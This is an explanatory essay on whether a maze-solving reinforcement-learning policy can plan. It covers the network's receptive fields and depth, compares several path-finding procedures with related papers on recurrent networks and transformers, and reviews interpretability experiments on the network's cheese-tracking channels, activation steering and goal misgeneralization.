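Most routes are longer than the minimum because they have to go around walls. The generator places rooms two squares apart and opens the square between some of them, so a 25×25 maze has 13 × 13 = 169 rooms. A single corridor through all of them would take 336 moves. Kruskal's algorithm is extremely unlikely to produce that maze, but the longest possible route grows quickly with maze size, from 16 moves in a 5×5 maze to 30 in a 7×7 maze and 96 in a 13×13 maze. In the smallest mazes, flood fill could trace nearly every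 route that can occur, so the limit on depth gives little evidence about how the network solves them.

### A corridor that doubles back

Suppose the mouse stands at a fork between a western and an eastern corridor in a 25×25 maze. The cheese is eight squares directly north, behind several walls. The eastern corridor goes 12 squares east, 2 north, 12 west and 2 north, then repeats this pattern once and reaches the cheese after 56 moves. The western corridor leads somewhere else.

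At the cheese-tracking layer, the receptive field of an activation over the mouse extends 8.6 squares, far enough for the network to detect cheese nearby to the north. The corridor's eastern turns are 12 squares away, so no activation over the mouse in this layer can depend on whether the long stretches connect there.

A strict flood fill from the mouse covers 13 of the 56 moves by the last convolution, ending just past the first corner. A generous fill covers 27 and ends just after the second stretch, still on the mouse's side of the maze. Positions on the 8×8 grid are 3.1 squares apart, but neighbouring stretches of the corridor are only 2 squares apart. One position can stand for two stretches, so the network would need separate channels to tell them apart.

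A rule based on direction does not have this problem, but it gives no reason to prefer east here, because the cheese is due north and both openings point sideways.

### What the dense layer adds

Unlike a convolution, the dense layer has a separate weight for each channel at each position, so each of its 256 sums can directly combine an activation in the bottom-left corner with one in the top-right. The dense layer has about 57% of the maze network's weights. Trumpp and colleagues put its share at 84% in the standard network, which is a quarter as wide.

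This allows the network to use two fills at once, one starting from the cheese and the other from the mouse. The mouse's fill has a separate channel for each opening, so the squares reached by going east are marked differently from those reached by going west. If the eastern fill and the cheese's fill overlap anywhere, east is the right way. A convolution can detect the overlap at each position, and the dense layer can sum the results across the board and raise the score for moving east.

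Together, the two fills cover twice the distance, 26 squares in the strict version and 54 in the generous one. In the corridor above, the strict version would leave 30 moves untraced and the generous version 2. The generous version would now trace the shortest corner-to-corner routes in a 25×25 maze, but only if the trained network used every layer almost perfectly. It would still fail on longer routes.

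The dense layer can't extend the fills any further because it takes its weighted sums only once, and flood fill needs many rounds, each using the result of the one before. After the dense layer, the network has one more ReLU and one more set of weighted sums, which produce the action scores. These steps can combine evidence from different places, but they are too few for many more rounds of flood fill.

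To test how much Procgen agents need the flattening step, Trumpp and colleagues replaced it with global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole grid, so the dense layer no longer receives separate values for separate positions. Across all sixteen games, their largest network with pooling scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the largest IMPALA network they tested, with 35% fewer weights. The gains were largest in games where the picture does not stay centred on the player, and Maze's picture is not centred on the player either.

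They also moved the player and the other fish around the picture in Bigfish, a game in which a fish eats smaller fish, keeping their relative positions the same. The action probabilities of the original, flattened network changed substantially, while those of the version with averaging were much more stable. The flattened network had evidently learned to depend on absolute position. This could help a policy that heads for a fixed corner, although the experiment didn't use Maze.

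If a network can do well after averaging, its convolutions must already have worked out most of what it needs to choose an action. In the maze network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* found that many channels in the last convolutional layer have clear meanings such as "go up" or "go right". The network therefore chooses its direction at least partly before the dense layer, where information can travel only as far as the convolutions carry it.

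### Distant pixels have less influence

An activation's theoretical receptive field includes every pixel that can affect it, but some pixels affect it more than others. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured how much an activation changes when each pixel changes slightly. They call the region with a non-negligible effect the effective receptive field, and found that it is usually much smaller than the theoretical one.

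The reason is that pixels near the centre of the field can reach the activation by more paths than pixels near the edge. With four layers of windows three wide, counting along one dimension, the centre pixel has 19 paths. The pixels beside it have 16, the next ones 10, then 4, and a pixel at the very edge has only 1. With more layers, the distribution of influence approaches a bell curve whose width grows with the square root of the number of layers. The theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the effective field becomes a smaller fraction of it as layers are added.

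For equal weights and windows three wide, the formula from Luo and colleagues gives the bell curve a variance of 2/3 for each layer. If positions are $s$ pixels apart, that becomes $\tfrac{2}{3}s^2$. The maze network has two convolution or pooling operations with $s = 1$, six with $s = 2$, six with $s = 4$ and four with $s = 8$. Treating pooling as an average and ignoring the shortcuts, the standard deviation at the last convolution is

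$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}\,(2\cdot 1 + 6\cdot 4 + 6\cdot 16 + 4\cdot 64)} = \sqrt{252} \approx 15.9 \text{ pixels}$$

or about 6 squares. Most of the influence would then come from within about 12 squares, compared with a theoretical reach of 27. The opposite end of a 25×25 maze would be almost four standard deviations away.

This estimate describes a network before training, and the effective field of a real network can be smaller or larger. Luo and colleagues found that shortcuts like those in the residual blocks shrink the effective field and that training enlarges it. One of their networks, which labelled objects in street scenes, had a theoretical field 505 pixels wide, but its effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after. Another, an image classifier with 17 residual blocks, had a theoretical field more than twice as wide as the picture, but its effective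 field did not fill the picture even after training.

Those networks did not have to find a route, whereas the maze policy earned its reward by reaching cheese that was often far away, so training may have strengthened the few paths through the network that carry distant information. A small effective field makes it less likely, but not impossible, that the network uses information from across the board. It could also help explain why the cheese attracts the mouse more when it is close in a straight line, even after Mini and colleagues account for path length, though other explanations also fit that result.

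The architecture sets a narrower limit. The network has access to the whole maze by its last convolution, but it cannot trace a long, winding route square by square in one forward pass. It might still trace short stretches in parallel and join them.

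## Can a network find a long path in few layers?

The argument from depth assumes that a network must follow a corridor square by square. Other procedures finish in far fewer rounds, where a round is one simultaneous update of every part of the maze. The small maze below is enough to compare four of them.

```
. . . . . # .
. # # # # # .
. # . . C # .
. # . # # # .
. # . . . . .
. # # # # # .
M . . . . . .
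```

M is the mouse, C is the cheese and # is a wall. The mouse can go north or east. The northern corridor is 10 squares long and ends one wall away from the cheese. The eastern corridor reaches the cheese in 16 moves: 6 east, 2 north, 4 west, 2 north and 2 east. A side corridor of 4 squares branches off the eastern corridor at the right-hand edge.

### Flood fill and dead-end filling

A flood fill that starts at the cheese reaches the mouse after 16 rounds. The maze has no loops, so the fill can only arrive through the correct opening, which is to the east. If a second fill started from the mouse at the same time, the two would meet after 8 rounds. The number of rounds grows with the length of the route, so a single fill in the Procgen network, which can cover 13 to 27 squares, falls short in large mazes.

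Dead-end filling removes wrong turns rather than tracing the correct path. In each round, every open square with at most one open neighbour becomes a wall, unless it holds the mouse or the cheese. The side corridor disappears after 4 rounds and the northern corridor after 10. The mouse then has only one open neighbour, to the east. One convolution followed by a ReLU can compute a round, because counting open neighbours is a weighted sum over a 3×3 window.

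The length of the route doesn't affect how many rounds dead-end filling takes. If a maze had a route of 300 moves and no dead end longer than four squares, four rounds would solve it. The procedure does depend on the maze having no loops, because every square on a loop has at least two open neighbours and so would never become a wall.

### Repeated squaring

The third procedure keeps a table of which squares connect to which. Let $R_d(i,j)$ be 1 if the mouse could walk from square $i$ to square $j$ in at most $d$ moves, and 0 otherwise. If $i$ connects to some square $k$ within $d$ moves, and $k$ connects to $j$ within $d$ moves, then $i$ connects to $j$ within $2d$:

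$$R_{2d}(i,j) = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad \sum_k R_d(i,k)\,R_d(k,j) > 0$$

The sum is an entry in the product of the matrix $R_d$ with itself, so each squaring doubles the distance the table covers. To choose a move, the network treats the mouse's square as a wall and looks up which neighbouring square still connects to the cheese. The eastern neighbour is 15 moves from the cheese, so the table needs to go from $d = 1$ to $d = 16$, which takes four rounds. The longest route that could fit in a 25×25 maze is 336 moves, which would take nine rounds.

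This speed requires a wider network. The small maze has 31 open squares, so its table has 961 entries. A 25×25 maze has 337 open squares and 113,569 entries, and squaring the table directly takes about 38 million products. Liu and colleagues point out that making a network shallower often requires exponentially more width. The increase is much smaller here, because the table grows only quadratically with the number of open squares, but 38 million products are still far more than any layer of the maze network could compute. Convolutions are also poorly suited to squaring the table, because it requires combining facts about distant squares.

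### Merging blocks

The fourth procedure divides the maze into blocks. For each block, it stores a table of which border squares connect to each other inside the block. It then joins four blocks into one larger block and computes the same table for the new border. It can drop interior squares from the table, except for the cheese and the mouse's neighbours.

With an extra row and column of wall, the small maze measures 8×8, and three levels of merging cover it, producing blocks of 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8. A 25×25 maze needs five levels. A level can take several rounds because a corridor may cross between the smaller blocks more than once, as the eastern corridor does when it crosses between the four 4×4 blocks four times.

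A 4×4 block has 12 border squares, so it has 66 pairs to store. An 8×8 block has 378 pairs, and a 16×16 block has 1,770. Each time the blocks double in width, there are fewer of them, so the total number of pairs for the whole maze stays fairly steady, but each position on the coarser grid needs about five times as many channels as before.

| Procedure | Rounds on the 7×7 maze | What sets the number of rounds | Numbers to store for a 25×25 maze |
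|---|---|---|---|
| Flood fill | 16 | Length of the route | About 1 per square |
| Dead-end filling | 10 | Length of the longest dead end | About 1 per square |
| Repeated squaring | 4 | Logarithm of the route's length | 113,569 |
| Merging blocks | 3 levels, some with several rounds | Logarithm of the maze's width | Up to 1,770 per 16×16 block |

Merging blocks suits a convolutional network best, because pooling also combines neighbouring positions into a coarser grid. The block of about 3×3 squares at each position of the maze network's 8×8 grid has 8 border squares and 28 pairs of them, which would fit in 128 channels. A single convolution could then carry a fill through up to seven squares of winding corridor inside the block, whereas the generous flood-fill budget allows about three. So 27 squares is not a strict limit for every procedure. But the network has no more pooling, so its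 four remaining convolutions and one dense layer would have to join 64 blocks, and training would also have to discover the encoding.

### Solving a maze without searching

Dead-end filling does not meet the search criterion. It uses the position of the cheese only to avoid removing that square, and the correct path is what remains. It never holds two candidate routes or scores a route.

Flood fill and repeated squaring come slightly closer to search, because they determine whether each opening leads to the cheese. One could call the openings candidates and the yes-or-no answers scores. But neither procedure represents a sequence of moves or predicts how good that sequence would be. A policy that used either one would have a target and could reliably reach it without comparing plans.

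The number of layers therefore has different effects on whether a network can solve a maze and whether it searches. A shallow network might solve a maze with a very long route by dead-end filling, without searching. Another might compare two possible three-square stretches, which would meet the criterion for search on a small scale, and still fail to solve a large maze.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) is a theoretical account of depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backtracks to try another. Most earlier proofs that networks can learn path-finding concern trees, which are graphs with at most one path between any two points. The paper argues that trees largely remove the need for genuine search. A Procgen maze is a tree, but it can still be unclear at a fork which way leads to the cheese.

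### Value iteration networks

Tamar and colleagues introduced value iteration networks in 2016, with a planning procedure built into the architecture. Value iteration gives each square a value that reflects how much reward the agent can collect from there. Each round updates all the values at once:

$$V_{\text{new}}(x) = \max_a \big[\, r(x,a) + \gamma\, V(x_a) \,\big]$$

Here $x_a$ is the square that action $a$ leads to from $x$, $r(x,a)$ is the immediate reward, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A convolution computes the expression in brackets, with one channel per action, and the maximum over those channels gives the new values. The network repeats this step with the same weights, and training adjusts the rewards and the effects of the actions.

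These networks score each move by the reward it leads to and choose the move with the highest score, so they come closer to the search criterion than the four procedures above. But the designers built in that comparison, so its presence is not evidence that training would produce it in an ordinary network. The procedure is also as slow as flood fill, because the cheese's value spreads only one square per round.

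A later version shows how many rounds this takes in practice. In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (2024), the best depth was always the largest tried: 200 layers for mazes 15 and 25 squares wide, 600 for 35 squares, and 5,000 for 100 squares. In the largest mazes, the 5,000-layer network succeeded about 100% of the time when the shortest path had up to 200 steps, and about 88% when it had more than 1,200. The original design succeeded in fewer than 40% of those mazes even when the path had at most 100 steps.

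### Recurrent networks that solve larger mazes

In *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained general-purpose convolutional networks, with no built-in planner, to mark every pixel on the path between two points in a picture of a maze. Some networks were feedforward, and others applied one block of layers repeatedly. At depths of 8 to 44 layers, counting repeats, the two kinds performed almost equally well when their depths were equal. Deeper networks generally did better, even on mazes as small as 13×13. At any given depth, accuracy was highest on 9×9 mazes and lowest on 13×13 mazes.

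A recurrent network can also run for more repetitions after training than during it. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) trained networks on 9×9 mazes with at most 30 repetitions, then tested them on much larger mazes with more repetitions. Two changes made this work. The network received the original picture again at every repetition, so it could not lose information about the maze. Training also sometimes started from a half-finished solution, which discouraged the network from learning steps that only worked at a particular repetition.

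With both changes, the networks solved 97% of 59×59 mazes on average. Without the half-finished starting points they solved 83%, and without the repeated picture they failed. Feedforward networks with the same effective depth as 30 repetitions also failed. The best recurrent networks solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201×201, and 20 of the 26 failures had only one wrong pixel. They used about 2,000 repetitions on these mazes, or roughly 10,000 convolutional layers.

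Bansal and colleagues also replaced a network's activations partway through with activations from a different maze. The network recovered and solved the maze in its input. A procedure that keeps correcting its current answer against the input image would be expected to do this.

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, asked which procedure one of these networks had learned. They compared its output with that of dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes, some with loops, and the two matched exactly in 98.8% of cases. Like dead-end filling, the network left loops in its answer.

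But the network had been trained only on mazes whose starting point was a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues allowed the starting point to have more than one open neighbour, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, even though dead-end filling would still have worked. The failures had no clear pattern, and extra repetitions did not help. This is a serious weakness in a game-playing policy, because forks are where the mouse has to choose a direction.

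New networks trained on data that included mazes with loops were more accurate overall but worse at larger mazes, and their answers were harder to match to any known procedure. Knutson and colleagues conclude that the original network learned dead-end filling only approximately. They suggest goal misgeneralization as a cause, since dead-end filling and true path-finding gave the same answers in every maze that network was trained on.

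If their reading is right, one of the best examples of a network that generalises to far larger mazes does not compare routes. It was also easier to train than a game-playing policy, because it received the full correct path as the answer to every maze instead of a reward at the end.

### Transformers on graphs

A transformer's attention step can copy information between any two tokens, however far apart, which makes something like repeated squaring possible. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on graphs made of points (vertices) joined by one-way links (edges). The input listed the edges, a start and a goal, and the network had to name the next vertex on a path to the goal.

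They measured difficulty by lookahead, which is the length of the correct path or of the longest wrong branch from the start, whichever is shorter. The 7×7 maze above would have a lookahead of 10, because finding that the northern corridor is a dead end settles the choice.

Finding a path in an ordinary random graph rarely requires a lookahead of more than one or two. A six-layer network trained on such graphs did badly at larger lookaheads. Saparov and colleagues then generated graphs with evenly spread lookaheads and removed the patterns that a network could exploit as shortcuts. A network with the same architecture learned to solve nearly all of these graphs, including ones it had not seen.

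To find out how, they changed individual attention weights, checked which changes affected the answer, and reconstructed the chain of operations behind each prediction. In the network trained on the balanced graphs, more than 90% of the examples at every lookahead fitted one procedure, which they call path merging. Each vertex stores a set of vertices that it can reach. In each layer, it copies the set of a vertex at the edge of its own set and merges the two, so the sets can double in size. This is close to repeated squaring, and the number of vertices the network can explore grows exponentially with its layers. An untrained network showed almost no sign of the procedure. Saparov and colleagues call this search, in the sense of exploring a graph, but it doesn't clearly meet the stricter criterion, because the network computes which vertices are reachable and doesn't score alternative paths.

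The trained networks did not always merge the largest sets available, probably because they had more layers than these graphs required. Saparov and colleagues also caution that the networks may use other algorithms or heuristics on some examples.

A network can have enough layers for a fast procedure and still fail to learn it. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on graphs of up to 50 vertices, repeating each experiment with 14 random starting points. As the graphs got bigger, the fraction of runs that learned the task fell towards zero. Larger networks did not fix this. On graphs of up to 31 vertices (the number of open squares in the 7×7 maze), the amount of training needed showed no clear relation to network size, which ranged from 0.9 million to 60 million weights. Letting the network write out intermediate steps made the task easier, but learning was still difficult on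 larger graphs.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They studied a simplified transformer that has to decide which vertices connect to each other. In their construction, each layer multiplies three copies of the current table, so the distance covered triples with each layer instead of doubling. With $L$ layers, the network can handle every graph whose longest shortest path has at most $3^L$ steps. If its weights are not negative, it will fail on some graph whose longest shortest path is one step longer. Three layers would cover 27 steps, more than enough for the 16 moves in the small maze.

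Ye and colleagues found that training strengthens the part of the network that does the multiplication when most graphs fall within this limit. When many graphs exceed it, training instead strengthens a shortcut that counts each vertex's connections and guesses that two well-connected vertices are joined. Ordinary two-layer transformers scored almost perfectly on random graphs with 20 vertices but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains of ten vertices, even though the longest path in each chain had 9 steps, exactly the two-layer limit. Networks trained only on graphs within the limit learned the exact method.

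This result is about transformers, but the same thing could happen to the maze policy. If many of its training mazes have routes too long for its fifteen convolutions, training may favour a heuristic even in small mazes, where the network is deep enough to find the path exactly.

### Very deep feedforward policies

Adding layers to a feedforward policy is the most direct test of whether its depth was the obstacle. Wang and colleagues did this with simulated robots in mazes, and the gains extended well beyond the U-shaped maze described earlier. The scores below are again the number of timesteps, out of 1,000, that the robot spent near the goal.

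| Maze | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ant U5-Maze | 0.97 | 61 |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Performance often jumped at a particular depth, such as 8 layers in Ant Big Maze, which uses a four-legged robot, and 64 layers in Humanoid U-Maze. In Humanoid U-Maze, performance kept improving as depth increased to 1,024 layers.

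A higher score can come from better movement rather than better route-finding. At 256 layers, the humanoid in the U-shaped maze learned to throw itself over the wall, or to sit on it and wriggle across, so it no longer had to go around.

Another experiment is better evidence that depth helps with routes. Wang and colleagues trained ants only on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested them on goals up to 6 units away around the bend of a U-shaped maze. Networks with 4 layers reached only the nearest test goal. Networks with 64 layers sometimes reached the farthest one, so they had joined short trips into a longer one they had never trained on.

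Even this doesn't require the policy to plan when it acts. Because the layouts are fixed, training can gradually store in the weights an estimate of the distance from every position to every goal. The policy can then take whichever action reduces that distance, without representing the rest of the route.

Several follow-ups in 2026 reached similar or better results with far fewer layers. *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (Klein, Lang and colleagues, 2026) changed how the critic measures distance. The standard critic turns the robot's situation and its goal into two points and takes the straight-line distance between them, which fits a maze badly. Klein and colleagues placed the points in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which distances behave like those along the branches of a tree. In Humanoid U-Maze, their 64-layer agents beat the 1,024-layer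 agents and trained more than 12 times faster.

They also compared 16-layer critics on pairs of positions that were close in a straight line but far apart by the route. The standard critic tended to point the ant at the wall, while the hyperbolic critic did not. Klein and colleagues suggest that very deep standard networks use some of their layers to correct for the wrong geometry. That correction would be part of a learned map of one maze, so the number of layers it takes is weak evidence of how many steps a network needs to plan a route through a new one.

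*ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) trained the distance between the two points to match the time the robot takes to reach the goal. It builds on *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which the critic predicts when the robot will arrive. Across seven tasks, including four ant mazes, its eight-layer networks learned faster than competing networks with up to 64 layers.

Changing the actions also helped. In *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), networks that chose three actions at once needed only 2 layers to match a standard 16-layer network in Ant Hardest Maze, although extra depth still improved them. *ANCRe* (2026) repeated the original kind of experiment with 16 and 64 layers and found that standard residual networks use their added depth poorly. The number of layers at which a policy first succeeds in these mazes is therefore a poor estimate of the number of sequential steps the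 task requires.

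## What does the cheese-seeking maze policy compute?

The maze network has fifteen convolutions, too few to trace a long route square by square. It could still use short flood fills, dead-end filling or rules of thumb based on direction. To find out which, researchers have to observe how the mouse moves and then examine the activations that cause those moves. Mini and colleagues did both, and later work on this network builds on their results.

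### The training set-up

Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen maze networks that differed only in where the cheese could appear. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the one trained with the cheese on a random open square in the top-right 5×5 region. It trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million timesteps, or about 2,000 per level. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), repeatedly adjusts the policy by small amounts to favour actions that turn out better than expected. Each timestep of delay multiplied the reward's value by 0.999, so reaching the cheese sooner was worth slightly more. By the end of training, the mouse reached the cheese in nearly every episode.

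The network had to learn to bring the mouse to the 5×5 region and then find the cheese inside it. Going to the corner and stopping there would often have missed the cheese.

When Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it, sometimes went to the top-right corner, and occasionally did neither. In one maze, the mouse came within three squares of the cheese and carried on to the corner.

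### Predicting where the mouse goes

The routes to the cheese and to the corner often start out the same, and the decision square is where they split. Mini and colleagues ran the network on 10,000 random mazes and discarded those that had no decision square or had the cheese in the region where it was placed during training. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often.

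They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature of a maze a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. Three features, all distances, raised the accuracy to 82.4% on mazes not used in the fitting. The larger each distance was, the less likely the mouse was to reach the cheese.

| Features in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
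| All three distances | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese | 81.7% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. In the online version of the study, Mini and colleagues show one maze where the mouse takes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and another where it won't take a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner. Dropping either of the other two features lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. Those two have a correlation of 0.89, so either can largely replace the other.

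### What a planner would do

Suppose a planner values the cheese at $v_c$ and the corner at $v_k$, and discounts both by a factor $\gamma$ for every step it takes to get there. At a decision square $d_c$ steps from the cheese and $d_k$ steps from the corner, it goes to the cheese if

$$v_c\,\gamma^{d_c} > v_k\,\gamma^{d_k}$$

This rule does not use straight-line distance. Suppose the cheese is ten steps from the decision square in each of two mazes. In the first, it is at the end of a straight corridor. In the second, the corridor bends back on itself, so the cheese is two squares away in a straight line, behind a wall. If the corner is equally far in both mazes, the planner makes the same choice in both, but the regression predicts that the network will go for the cheese more often in the second.

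Even the number of steps should have little effect on a planner with the discount used in training, because 20 extra steps reduce the value of the cheese by only 2%.

Peli Grietzer, who did the statistics for the study, argued in a follow-up that the straight-line effects seem to rule out planners with a fixed value for the cheese and a fixed value for the corner. More complicated objectives might still fit. For example, an agent might gain a little value on every timestep near the corner and a fixed amount from the cheese, without knowing that reaching the cheese ends the game. Grietzer doubted that such models would hold up under closer testing, but had not tested them. A planner that misjudged route lengths could also show straight-line effects.

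The evidence is weakest for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. A statistician told the team that no simple, rigorous method suited such closely correlated features. On a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping this feature did not reduce accuracy. Mini and colleagues fitted the three features to thirteen of the networks, with about 550 mazes for each. This feature's weight was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one, while the other two features had negative weights in all thirteen. Grietzer was confident that the other two influence the mouse's choice but only weakly believed that this one does.

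The team also edited mazes by hand to lengthen the route from the decision square to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same. After this edit, the network gave a lower probability to the first move towards the cheese. A rule that used only the direction of the cheese would not react to this edit, so the network must have some information about the route.

Grietzer thought the results fit shard theory better than the idea that the policy has a single fixed objective. Shard theory holds that reinforcement learning gives agents many separate influences on their decisions, called shards. Each shard has more effect in situations like those where it earned reward, so cheese should attract the mouse most when it is close to both the mouse and the corner.

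### Channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues examined the 128 channels about halfway through the network and picked out eleven whose activations moved when the cheese moved. Channel 55's activations, for example, are positive where the cheese is and negative elsewhere.

To test what these channels do, the researchers ran the network on a second maze and copied the eleven channels' activations into the forward pass for the first maze. If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, copying them from a maze with the cheese in the same place would change nothing. Across 200 mazes, this copying changed the most probable action at the decision square in 11% of cases. Copying from a maze with the cheese somewhere else changed it in 40%. The channels therefore affect the mouse mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry some other information.

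A second measure showed a smaller difference. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the cheese positions differed and by 0.88% when they matched. For eleven channels chosen at random from the rest, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, had expected a stronger result. The average could obscure large changes at a few important squares, since most squares are in corridors where the mouse has little to decide.

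### Steering the mouse with one activation

If channel 55 carries the position of the cheese, changing its activations should move the mouse's target. When Mini and colleagues set one of them to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations in that layer unchanged, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze.

They scored each target square by the probabilities of the moves on the direct route to it. If the route has $t$ steps, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the policy takes the right action $a_i$ at square $s_i$, the score is

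$$P = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

The score is a kind of average probability per step, which makes long and short routes comparable. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, the mean score over all open squares was 0.647 when the researchers changed only channel 55 and 0.695 when they changed all eleven channels. The chance of completing a whole route is much lower. If each step of a ten-step route had a probability of 0.65, the mouse would walk it without a mistake about 1.3% of the time, although it might still arrive after a detour.

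Real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit, so the network must also register the cheese outside these eleven channels.

The edits worked less well in larger mazes and for targets far from the usual route between the start and the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues roughly estimated that, in the largest mazes, they could steer the mouse towards the top left 50% of the time and towards the bottom right 14% of the time. When they copied activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse still usually went to the top right.

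The network may be able to find a route to the bottom right despite these failures. The mouse often ignores real cheese there too, so the network may detect the target but give it too little weight.

### Subtracting the cheese

The researchers also found a way to make the mouse mostly ignore the cheese. With the mouse at its starting square, they recorded the activations of the same layer with and without cheese in the maze. They then subtracted the difference, called the cheese vector, from the activations at every timestep, wherever the mouse was. Across 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square. Random changes of a similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent.

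Adding the cheese vector had little effect. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. Both results make sense if subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one place in the picture, since strengthening the signal would change little in a network that already detects the cheese. In a few mazes, however, the mouse behaved differently when the vector was subtracted than when the cheese was actually removed.

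Mini and colleagues made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a copy whose top-right open square was higher up. Adding it made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, so the two tendencies are at least partly separate in this layer.

A reader of the online version suggested applying the subtraction to later and later layers, starting from the raw picture, where it would erase the cheese. The reader argued that the network must have started planning its moves at the layer where the subtraction stopped working. But a heuristic could produce the same result, because it also has to turn the position of the cheese into a choice of direction at some point.

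### Belief or motivation?

Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A reader objected that the channel might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. When the cheese moves, an agent's model of the world should change first, and the channel behaves as such a model would.

Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the mouse towards a place in the maze, which depends on where the cheese is, if there is any. By this definition, changing where the network locates the cheese is one way to change the motivation. Turner also argued that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that don't look like motivations on their own.

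Grietzer gave a different reason. If the several channels that encode the cheese's position were just copies of one belief, they should be interchangeable, but they seem to encourage the mouse to pursue the cheese under slightly different conditions. Setting an activation in channel 88 had much the same effect as setting one in channel 55, while channel 42 affected only certain parts of the maze.

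The reader accepted that editing a belief can redirect this mouse, but doubted that the method would work on a more capable agent, which might respond to a false belief with a complicated and unexpected plan. The reader thought that changing what the agent values, for example by editing a utility function, might give more reliable control. Turner agreed that redirecting an advanced system in this way was probably impractical, and was more interested in how training forms motivations.

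Settling the dispute would do little to show whether the network searches, because editing channel 55 would redirect the network whether it plans or follows a rule such as "move towards nearby cheese".

### How close the cheese has to be

In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner (writing as TurnTrout) asked readers to predict the results before publishing them. One reader, who had already heard a little about the findings, guessed that the mouse would go to the cheese if it was within about five squares and otherwise head for the top right.

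Experiments in 2024 found a similar distance, using 15×15 mazes with no inner walls. Without cheese, the network clearly preferred the top-right corner only when the mouse was near an edge or another corner, and showed no consistent direction in the middle. Adding cheese changed the preferred moves near it but had little effect farther away.

The researcher then kept the cheese in the bottom-left corner, moved the mouse away along the diagonal, and measured how much the cheese changed the activations at each layer. In the early layers, the change hardly depended on where the mouse was. From the third block on, it was larger when the mouse was close. The effect was strongest in the fully connected layer after the convolutions, and had faded considerably when the mouse was four squares away diagonally.

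Despite this fading, probes could still detect whether the maze contained cheese almost perfectly at nearly every layer, with accuracy falling to about 90% at the policy's output. Another probe estimated the straight-line distance between mouse and cheese very accurately from the layer with the cheese-tracking channels. But in a maze without walls, straight-line distance and path length are almost the same, so this probe cannot show which one the network represents.

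The architecture doesn't explain the short range either, since the receptive field in the cheese-tracking layer already extends about nine squares each way. Some of the fading could come from distant pixels having less influence, but training is a simpler explanation. Grietzer noted that in nearly all training mazes, the route to the cheese split from the route to the corner inside the 5×5 region. Until the mouse got there, the exact position of the cheese didn't affect the best move, so training put little pressure on the network to respond to it from farther away.

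This is compatible with the finding that the mouse reached cheese outside its training region in 71.4% of mazes with a decision square. The decision square is on the way to the corner, so a mouse that is only following the route to the corner will often come close enough to the cheese for the cheese to affect its path.

All of these experiments used one network, and the empty mazes were very different from the training mazes. The comparison shows that activations change with distance, but not that this change causes the mouse to turn.

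### From a target to a direction

The network has to turn a target into a move. Another researcher looked for where this happens by making two mazes that differed in the position of a single wall. The way to the cheese was up in one maze and right in the other.

The activations of channel 121 in the last convolutional layer differed strongly between the two mazes. Across both mazes and their rotated versions, the channel's activations summed to about 36 in the two where the mouse had to go up, and to at most about 10 in the other six. Channel 73 behaved the same way for going right.

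These channels also show what goes wrong when the cheese is in an unfamiliar place. The researcher put the mouse on decision squares in 25×25 mazes and kept the cases in which channel 73's activations summed to more than 30. When the cheese was in its training region, the mouse went right, toward the cheese, 98% of the time. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went right 98% of the time, but this took it toward the cheese in only 33% of cases and toward the corner in 65%.

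To test whether such a channel causes the moves, the researcher put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes of size 15×15, where going up rarely helps. The unmodified network reached the cheese in 40% of the mazes, and the network with channel 121 set to zero reached it in 52%. The "go up" signal had evidently been steering the mouse away from the cheese.

The direction that these channels signal takes the walls into account, since moving one wall was enough to switch it.

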